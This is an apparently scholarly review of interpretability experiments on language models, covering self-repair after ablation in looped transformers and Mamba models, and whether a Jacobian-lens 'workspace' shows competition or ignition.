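A standard transformer runs each layer once per token. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so they have more opportunities to restore what an experimenter removed. Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens to two of them. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion, repeats a core of four layers, which Wang and Reid ran 16 times. They compared these with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

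Ouro rebuilds the contents of its workspace in every loop. Its developers trained it so that the next token can be read from the stream at the end of each loop. By then, the stream has therefore changed into a format close to the output's, and the next loop has to convert it back. Wang and Reid followed the concept "Italy" through a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens picked up only literal words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and again in the third, but the average linear map from one loop's middle layers to the next loop's did not carry it across.

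To see what this means for interventions, they swapped a concept in the middle of a computation and counted how often the answer changed to match. Swapping it in loops 2, 3 and 4 together worked in 38 percent of 192 trials, close to the 42 percent they got in Qwen. Swapping it in loop 2 alone worked in only 21 percent. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked 7th among all tokens at the end of loop 2. By loop 4 it had dropped to 44th, and the original answer was back in first place because the later loops had worked it out again from the text.

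Swaps can fail even without rebuilding. Swapping the concept in loop 4 alone worked in only 25 percent of trials, even though no later loop could undo the change. By then the original answer already ranked first, and the swap typically raised the new answer only to 11th.

Huginn, by contrast, usually computes a concept by the second or third repetition, and the concept remains readable through all 16. But an intervention works only within about two repetitions of the point for which the researchers computed the lens. Swapping a concept in only the last of three windows had exactly the same effect as swapping it in all three, while swapping it in only the second-to-last window worked in 3 percent of trials.

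The reason seems to be that Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition, so it keeps recomputing the concept rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid cut off this input halfway through, the answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th within one repetition, and then to about 40,000th, which is no better than chance. When they substituted the encoding of a different prompt, the model gave the answer to the new prompt in all 30 configurations they tried, even when they made the change after 12 repetitions.

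### A null result that depended on the width of the ablation

Wang and Reid also removed concepts without replacing them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and removed either the single direction for the concept in the question or the ten J-space directions that best reconstructed the stream. The table shows how many answers stayed correct:

| Where they removed it | One direction | Ten directions |
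|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers | 72% | 64% |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 100% | 14% |
| Huginn, last window only | 61% | 0% |
| Huginn, all three windows | 61% | 4% |

Removing one direction from loop 2 of Ouro left all 42 answers intact, but removing ten left only 6 intact. The later loops could evidently restore a single concept but not everything that loop 2 held. The narrow ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that loop 2 was dispensable. A single-head ablation could be misleading in much the same way in a model where several heads carry related information.

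Removing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer, and removing ten directions for random tokens left between 87 and 97 percent of answers correct. But the random tokens are an imperfect control, because directions that researchers chose for reconstructing the residual stream well will contain more of it than ten random ones. Part of the damage may therefore come from removing more of the stream rather than from removing the workspace's contents in particular.

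Almost two thirds of Qwen's answers survived the wider ablation, which is a problem for the view that the J-space controls access to the answer in an ordinary transformer. This result has at least two possible explanations, which the ablation can't distinguish. The information may have reached the output by another route, or the ablation may have left much of the relevant content in place, since J-space directions explain only about 4 percent of the variance in Qwen's residual stream and the lens has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

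### A robust workspace, or no single stage?

Someone who favours a workspace could regard Ouro's four loops as a single workspace refreshed four times. The contents appear at similar depths in each loop, and a swap works best when it covers all the remaining loops. On this view, rebuilding resembles the activity that sustains a content in the brain, which would explain why briefly disturbing the content fails to remove it.

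A critic could reply that no particular loop is necessary for a single concept. If "Italy" disappears in loop 2, loop 3 can derive it again from the text, so the answer doesn't have to pass through the workspace during loop 2.

The critic is right about single concepts, but this shows only that the model has several opportunities to use the same kind of stage. The evidence against a workspace would be much stronger if the model still answered correctly after an experimenter had thoroughly removed the concept from every loop. Removing one direction from all the later loops left 71 percent of Ouro's answers correct, which is some evidence against a workspace, but the ten-direction result makes it doubtful that removing one direction is thorough enough. On balance, I think the results favour a recurring stage over no stage, though only for this model.

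Huginn is a weaker candidate because it doesn't seem to hold anything. It lost the answer within one repetition of losing its input, whereas a person can remember a phone number after the page is gone. Wang and Reid still count it as having a workspace, since its contents affect reports and change with the demands of a task. But a store that needs constant input does little to bridge a delay in the sense Dehaene and Naccache describe.

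### Readable contents that a model may not need

Mamba models replace attention with a recurrent state, a running summary of the text that each layer updates at every token. A concept can therefore be represented in two places, the residual stream and the state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) extended the Jacobian lens to the state and found J-space contents there too.

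In Mamba-2, the lens recovered intermediate concepts more reliably from the recurrent state than from the residual stream across six kinds of task. When a prompt asked about the U.S. state where the Space Needle is located, for example, "Seattle" was the top concept in one layer's recurrent state from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer for part of the question and returned at the end.

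Yet when Wang and Reid removed the ten leading directions from the state, all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they did the same in the residual stream, 22 of the 37 stayed correct. They used a stricter control this time, removing a similar amount of variance without using the lens, and 22 or 26 answers stayed correct, depending on the version of the control. The damage in the stream was therefore no more than one would expect from removing that much variance of any kind, which adds to the doubts about the looped models' control.

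The lens may be part of the problem, because one entry of Mamba-2's residual stream is 128 times the typical size and makes the lens's directions for many tokens nearly parallel. After Wang and Reid removed this entry from the lens, the ablation left only 12 of 37 answers correct, so the new directions did matter more than the controls. But the corrected lens was worse at recovering concepts in three of the six kinds of task, which suggests that the best directions for reading a model aren't necessarily the ones it depends on.

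The result for the state doesn't rule out that it has influence. In a different task, Wang and Reid pushed the state toward a word that the model had not been about to output, and the word entered the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials. Random pushes never had this effect. The state may hold a spare copy of information in the residual stream, like the second route in He and Wu's dual-route models. Removing the same concept from both places at once would test this.

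### Recovery from a damaged input

The experiments above damage the model, but in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input. They treat this problem as related to the Hydra effect but distinct from it. They trained a small transformer with ten attention layers and no MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. When 40 percent of the numbers in a test sequence were wrong, the model still gave the right next number about half the time.

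To find out where the recovery happens, the researchers ran the model on a damaged sequence and replaced its activations at some positions with those from the intact sequence. In the first layer, correcting a damaged position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as correcting an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, correcting the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect came from correcting the final position. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

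Garg and Beck then disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the small model by making them attend equally to every earlier position. Accuracy on damaged sequences, averaged over layers, stayed close to normal. They conclude that the recovery depends on information that accumulates in the residual stream, not on particular heads.

This is evidence against an indispensable layer in that model, but the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal. Much of the redundancy is in the text. When a sequence always rises by 2, any two neighbouring numbers left intact are enough to infer the rule, and Garg and Beck always left the last number intact. The concentration at the final position isn't evidence of a workspace either, because any transformer has to bring the information there to predict the next token.

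### A synergistic core in the middle layers

If only some parts of a model can stand in for one another, it would help to know where those parts are. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question by measuring two kinds of information. Information from two sources is redundant if either source alone would provide it, and synergistic if only the two together do. The paper's example of synergy is depth perception, which relies on comparing the images from both eyes because neither image alone contains that depth information.

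Researchers recorded how strongly each attention head wrote to the residual stream while a model generated 100 tokens, then calculated the synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mainly redundant. The expert modules of a DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Earlier work had found a similar synergistic core in the human brain, in regions associated with a global workspace.

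Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' predictions more than removing heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy least. These results fit the idea that the middle layers combine information that no single head has. If they do, other heads should be less able to replace what is lost.

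But the measure is crude because it uses only the size of a head's output, so two heads whose outputs grow and shrink together count as redundant even if they write entirely different things. This may be why the result for early layers seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's finding that removing early heads tended to cause breakage, not repair. The most synergistic heads are also mostly in the middle layers, so the ablation results may partly reflect depth. Comparing heads within the same layer would help separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

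Even if the finding holds, synergy does not imply broadcast, because heads could combine information in many small groups without making any of it available to the rest of the model. The core and the J-space lie at similar depths, but showing that the synergistic heads read or write J-space contents would take a direct test.

### Criticisms of the workspace reading

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the method assumes what it is supposed to show. The lens selects directions for their effect on what the model will say, so we should expect them to be reportable. Hoel thinks most of the other findings follow as well. Later layers are likely to use information that strongly affects the output, and one could call this broadcast without learning anything new.

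This is a fair criticism of the evidence about reports. It works less well for inferences, because a direction that makes a model more likely to say "French" needn't make it give the franc as the currency. Wang and Reid's Mamba experiments show that an intervention can change what a model reports without changing what it infers. In Mamba-3, pushing the stream and the state toward a word put that word among the top five predictions in 677 of 728 trials. When the model had to use the new concept to answer a question, the same method produced the right answer in none of 90 trials, often because the model said the concept instead. Mamba-3 could answer only 27 of the 90 original questions, so it may have lacked the ability. Still, if reportable contents don't automatically take part in reasoning, finding that they do in Claude is informative.

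Hoel also questions the workspace's boundaries. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-space directions divides the layers into three fairly sharp blocks, which the Anthropic team compared to sensory, workspace and motor stages. The team acknowledged that its choice of where the workspace ends was somewhat post hoc. An early analysis of open models by someone else found no such sharp blocks, though Hoel cautions that it wasn't an exact replication.

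Wang and Reid's results for Qwen partly support each side. On a question about the largest land animal, related concepts that the model never wrote were absent from the first 20 layers and appeared in the middle ones, which suggests that the workspace has a real beginning. But some of these concepts persisted almost to the output. On a question about sport, the unwritten concepts disappeared before the last eight layers, so where the workspace ends may depend on the prompt.

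Butlin and colleagues are more sympathetic and don't object to the term "global workspace", but they distinguish three claims it could stand for. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream has the structure workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

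They consider the evidence strong for the weakest claim and suggestive for a unified stream. For example, some attention heads copy J-space contents more faithfully than other information, but only on average, and each head might handle just a fraction of the contents. Nobody has explained how information enters the J-space. The Anthropic team also did not show that the rest of the model consists of modules, so it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

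The large ablation in Claude can't show which of these claims is correct. Suppose one set of accessible representations served arithmetic and another served creative writing, and that the two used separate mechanisms and didn't influence each other. Removing both sets would impair flexible tasks and spare routine ones, just as removing a unified workspace would. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter could remove only the representations that serve one task and check whether those that serve the other change.

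## Whether compensation is a form of competition

Someone who believes that transformers have a workspace could argue that self-repair is evidence for one rather than against it. Contents compete for access to a workspace, so removing the leading content should let another one in. The changes that follow an ablation might be the result of this competition. Whether this is right depends on what becomes stronger after the ablation.

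### Rivals for something limited

In competition, rivals seek something limited, one rival's gain is another's loss, and the loser doesn't reach the processes that would have used it. Two applicants for one job compete in this sense, but two people taking a driving test on the same day don't, because one can pass without making the other fail.

The second mark suggests an experiment, the rival test. We weaken one candidate, leave its rival's sources of support alone, and see whether the rival gains. Three invented systems show that self-repair doesn't predict the result.

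In the first, answer A has support of 5, and a suppressor subtracts 40 percent of A's support, which leaves a final score of 3. Answer B scores 2. If an experimenter cuts A's support from 5 to 3, the suppressor subtracts only 1.2, and A's score is 1.8. This is self-repair by release, because A lost 2 units of support but its score fell by only 1.2. B now leads, although its score is still 2.

In the second, A and B divide a fixed total in proportion to their strength. With A at 6 and B at 2, their shares are 75 and 25 percent. Cutting A to 4 raises B's share to 33 percent, although B's strength hasn't changed. A's share falls to 67 percent. It would have fallen to 50 percent if the system had kept dividing by the old combined strength of 8, so dividing by the new one, 6, also repairs part of A's loss.

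In the third case, each answer inhibits the other by half its own final level. With support of 5 for A and 4 for B, A settles at 4 and B at 2. If the experimenter cuts A's support to 3.5, A settles at 2 and B at 3. A falls by 2, more than the 1.5 the experimenter removed, because B now inhibits it more strongly.

| System | A before | A after | B before | B after | Does B gain? | Is there self-repair of A? |
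|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Shared total | 75% | 67% | 25% | 33% | yes | yes |
| Mutual inhibition | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes | no, A loses extra |

The neural version of global workspace theory describes something like mutual inhibition, because the winning content suppresses the rest. That kind of competition makes a loss worse, which Rushing and Nanda's formula would count as breakage, so self-repair is a poor sign of mutual inhibition. Only competition for a shared total produces self-repair as a by-product.

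Studies of self-repair also tend to track a single answer, but the rival test needs at least two, and preferably an unrelated third as a control. If one measured probabilities, every token in the vocabulary would pass the test, because probabilities always add up to 1. Raw logits have a different problem, because the final normalization can raise them after an ablation. Mark Oskin ran into this in *Through the Looking Glass* when removing components that supported GPT-2's prediction. In raw logits, the ratio of the actual loss to the expected loss came out negative, so Oskin used the margin between the predicted token and its strongest competitor instead.

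### Testing the known mechanisms

Backup heads come closest to passing the rival test, because they contribute little while the name movers are working and more when the name movers are removed. But the competition that matters in a workspace is between messages, and both groups of heads supply the same name, "Mary", which gets through whichever group carries it.

Oskin found similar redundancy on ordinary text by searching for small sets of components that could produce a prediction by themselves, with everything else at that position set to zero. Running the search from two starting points often gave two sets that worked, and in about a fifth of these cases the sets had no components in common. In Baars's terms, such sets could form a coalition.

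Copy suppression works in the opposite direction from winner-take-all competition, in which the strongest candidate suppresses the others. The copy-suppressing head instead suppresses the leading candidate when that word has already appeared in the text. If an experimenter weakens the leading candidate, the head suppresses it less, which helps that same candidate. If another word took the lead, the head would probably suppress it too, provided it had also appeared earlier.

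The final normalization somewhat resembles the shared total, since removing one content can enlarge the others. But it rescales them all equally, so none is shut out, and the third mark of competition is missing.

The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues studied respond in proportion to the signal, with no threshold in the normal range. One would expect a threshold if they were competitors that became active only when the winner failed. The response also goes in the wrong direction for competition. If the Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong" were competing with "true", it should push harder against "true" as the evidence for "true" weakens, but it pushes less.

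### Adjacent layers that reverse each other

If competition is part of how a model normally works, it should also appear in runs without ablation. A natural candidate is the reversal between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found. They ran models on about 100,000 tokens of text and measured the cosine between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart mostly wrote vectors that were at right angles or reinforced each other.

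Models learn to do this. In OLMo 7B, whose developers released its training history, the pattern was absent after 5 percent of training, had begun to appear after 21 percent, and then strengthened. The MLP layers seem to do most of the cancelling.

The next layer's response also depends on the strength of the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they weakened it, the next layer opposed it less, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. They connect this to self-repair but warn that it may have a different cause, since a model never normally runs with a layer's output removed.

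The correction varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to a small addition along each of the directions the previous layer had written to most. The responses formed two clusters. In one, the layer roughly canceled the addition, and in the other it increased the addition by about half.

They interpret this as "propose and reject". A layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer, which can gather more context through attention, removes the ones that don't fit. For example, at the end of the number "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for the number's size, and the next might remove the first two. Some observations fit this idea. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break, whose role depends heavily on the surrounding text, received about 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".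 Corrections also became more common later in long texts, where there is more context to use.

If this is right, adjacent-layer correction has the third mark of competition, because a rejected feature is available to only one layer before it disappears. It needn't have the other two, since a layer can reject a feature that isn't competing with any other. For example, "thousand" may disappear because it doesn't fit the context, in which case it would disappear even if no earlier layer had promoted "million". If the two were competing, removing "million" would give "thousand" a better chance.

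The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's whole output, which weakened all its candidates together. They acknowledge that they didn't explicitly test the propose-and-reject hypothesis. The two clusters don't settle the question either, because a filter that always removes some directions and boosts others would also produce them. A better experiment would weaken one proposed feature and check whether the next layer then stops removing another.

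Whatever its purpose, this correction can't be the general explanation of self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers first found backup heads and copy suppression.

### Outpushed or pushed down

A more direct measure of conflict is how much of a model's activity opposes the token it predicts. Oskin added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels (parts of a head's output) in 18 models. The total contribution against the predicted token was typically seven times the net contribution in its favour. For a net of 10 logits, that is about 80 in favour and 70 against.

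Most of this opposition doesn't seem to be targeted, even though it resembles fierce competition. It comes from tens of thousands of components whose effects nearly cancel. In the main model, which has the same design as GPT-2 Small, a fixed linear function of the incoming stream accounted for 74 percent of what a typical layer added. Oskin regards most of this as upkeep, which carries information between layers and keeps many concepts organised in one vector.

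Oskin then compared actual rivals, using 100 pairs of positions in ordinary text for each of six models. The last four tokens were the same at both positions in a pair, but the model confidently predicted a different word at each. Each word was the top prediction at only one of the two positions, so Oskin could see what happened to it when it lost at the other.

The components still raised the loser's logit overall in at least 95 percent of pairs, but they raised the winner's more, and the winner led by a median of three to five logits. The loser's main supporters raised its logit by 48 to 73 percent as much as they did when it won. Oskin also looked for components that specifically held the loser back. Removing the eight that opposed it most made it the predicted token in 8 to 26 percent of pairs, depending on the model, but doing the same for any other token would have worked about as well.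 Removing eight of the winner's supporters changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of pairs.

Only one word can win, but each candidate word keeps its own support. In the same six models, the net push toward the runner-up was 63 to 84 percent of the push toward the winner, while a random word had essentially none.

Self-repair was also common in the main model. Removing the strongest supporters of a prediction lowered its logit by only 42 to 50 percent of what they had contributed. So a model can compensate a great deal without clear signs that its candidates suppress one another, which is fairly strong evidence against equating compensation with competition.

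This evidence isn't conclusive, because Oskin counts only what a component writes directly to the output. If one component keeps others that promote a competing word from becoming active, that word will appear to have less support, and the suppression won't be visible. This could explain some of the support that losing words lacked. Averages over ordinary text could also hide suppressors that matter only in particular kinds of sentence.

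### Where the competitive reading works best

The Pythia heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied do help one candidate by suppressing another. They lower the logit of the repeated name in the Mary-and-John sentences. The head in the 160-million-parameter model gives 93 percent of its attention to the second "John", and the corresponding heads in two larger models give it 34 and 53 percent.

Even so, "John" may be suppressed only because it is repeated. The head attends to the repeated name, and whether a name is repeated doesn't depend on how strongly the model favors "Mary". If so, weakening "Mary" would leave the suppression of "John" in place, and "John" wouldn't gain.

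A single attention head is a better example, because words compete for its limited attention, and a word that gets almost none contributes almost nothing to the head's output. For instance, when the name movers lost the signal that steers them away from "John", "John" gained attention and "Mary" lost it. This has all three marks of competition. But each head divides its attention separately, so a name that gets little attention in one head can still get most of it in another.

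*Retrieval and competition* (2026) also gives a clear case outside language. It studies a transformer trained on proteins, in which a small circuit supplies the model's prior about how a protein begins. The circuit's components are present at every position, but after the start of the protein, other components normally override them. Removing these competitors made the model apply the prior at every position, so the circuit gained influence, as the test requires. It is still unclear whether the competitors had been blocking the circuit or only outweighing its output.

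The best argument for reading compensation as competition would build on cases like these. Competition can be gradual, so the lack of a threshold in Ahmad and colleagues' results rules out only the all-or-none kind. A one-way pass also has no time for two contents to compete back and forth, so we should expect a series of small adjustments across layers. These points support the view that transformers contain many local contests, but a workspace needs one whose result holds for all the processes that might use the winner. A system can also use a shared channel without any such contest, as He and Wu showed when they fixed the weights in their workspace model and it answered about as many questions as before.

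### Capacity of the J-space

If a language model has a contest of the right kind, the J-space is the most promising place to find it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) estimates the J-space's capacity by counting how many of its directions can be used to reconstruct the residual stream before adding another helps no more than adding a random one. The median was about 25 in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

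Dehaene and Naccache note that this is well above the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They suspect that it overstates the number of separate ideas, because several directions can represent facets of the same thing. Another experiment supports this suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of 80 words and counted, at each comma, how many of the words were among the 25 highest-ranked J-space tokens in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were among those tokens at a time, and the number didn't grow as the list went on. Within a single layer, the count was one or two.

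Related words behaved differently. After only a few animals had appeared, nearly all 80 were active in the J-space, including those that hadn't appeared yet. The J-space seems to have represented the category "animals" by activating many of its members.

When the category changed, the old words disappeared quickly. After eight animals, a single color was enough to fill most of the top ranks with colors. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed for its whole block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Words could persist for a long time within a block, so it seems that the new category displaced them and that they didn't just fade with time.

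This is the strongest evidence so far for the first two marks, but it has two weaknesses. First, only 25 tokens can be in the top 25, so colors could push animals out of the count even if the animals were as active as before. Checking this would require measuring the activity along the animal directions before and after the switch. Second, each comma has its own residual stream, so nothing was actually removed. The animals remain in the streams at earlier positions, where attention heads can still retrieve them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that human working memory differs because it has no such lossless record. Content that loses its place at one token is therefore still available to processes that might use it later, while the third mark requires it to be unavailable to them.

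### Ambiguous inputs and ignition

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how Claude resolves an ambiguity. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

mixture = (1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A

As α increased from 0 to 1, the resulting activation in early layers moved smoothly along the line between pure B and pure A. From about layer 38, roughly a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one end and then switched abruptly to the other. The part of the activation in the J-space switched a little more sharply than the rest, and at an earlier layer.

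This resembles ignition in the neural theory, which Dehaene and Naccache describe as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. The result shows less about competition because the experiment builds in the trade-off. Raising α strengthens A and weakens B by the same amount, and any movement along the line toward A is also movement away from B. Applying the rival test would require holding B's embedding at a fixed strength, varying only A's, and measuring each along its own direction.

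Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the most ambiguous mixtures. For each pair of countries, they chose the α at which the average response was balanced and compared the 40 sentences. In the middle layers, most responses were close to pure A or pure B.

In people, a split like this is striking because the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different occasions. A fixed model computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input, so the variation has to come from the sentences. Differences between items can look like two states, because at a given strength some items are above their threshold and others are below it. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) simulated data in which responses vary smoothly but items have different thresholds, then applied a two-state test designed for brain recordings. The test wrongly reported two states in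 989 of 12,000 smooth datasets, and in 651 of 1,000 where the thresholds varied most.

The Claude result doesn't depend entirely on that comparison, because Gurnee and colleagues also found abrupt switches within single sentences as they varied α. Those switches are good evidence that the middle layers settle on one reading. The split across sentences adds little, since we would expect it if each sentence switches abruptly at a slightly different α.

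Another attempt to measure ignition has a similar limitation. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) lists competitive inhibition among the requirements for ignition, along with a shared medium, self-amplifying activity and limited capacity. At each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to recover a fact about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and measured how steeply its accuracy rose from layer to layer. Because each classifier follows one kind of information, the index can't show whether one content inhibits another. The average steepness for ordinary transformers was 130, which by Rahbar's formula means the rise takes 4.39/130, or about 0.03, of a layer. Since there are no measurements between layers, this means little more than that accuracy often jumps from one layer to the next. Rahbar had also predicted from the theory that stronger inputs would make the transitions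 steeper, but they didn't.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". On their view, a content should be either fully present in the workspace or absent, and whether it enters should depend on whether other contents are already there. They propose showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space ignites, its response should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers should respond more strongly as the contrast rises. Gurnee and colleagues are similarly cautious and report only some degree of competition for access.

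### Doing two things at once

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed giving the model two tasks at once, to look for the kind of interference that people show. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, which were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, 3² − 2.

Two concepts barely interfered with each other. When one was among the top ten J-space tokens at some point in the sentence, the other was there too 46 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in a control that paired unrelated runs. A concept and a computed answer interfered more. They shared a token only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the control. The computed answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence on 95 percent of trials when the computation was the only task, but on 72 percent when Claude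 also had a concept to think about.

This resembles a rival test in reverse, because adding one content made another less likely to appear. It suggests that calculating uses a limited resource that merely holding a concept in mind does not. The effect is moderate, perhaps because the model can work on the concept at one token of the sentence and the sum at another. A stricter experiment would give the model only one token to do both. It would also need a control whose second instruction is equally long but requires only routine processing, in case the extra instruction is a distraction.

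None of these experiments removes the winning content. For a direct test, researchers could take a list that has just switched from animals to colors, remove the color directions throughout the workspace layers, and check whether the animals return more than an unrelated category does. They would then ask the model a question whose answer depends on the current category. If the animals came back and the model used them, compensation in that case would be competition. If the colors came back, the model would have repaired the loss by recomputing the same content, as Ouro did when its original answer returned after a swap.
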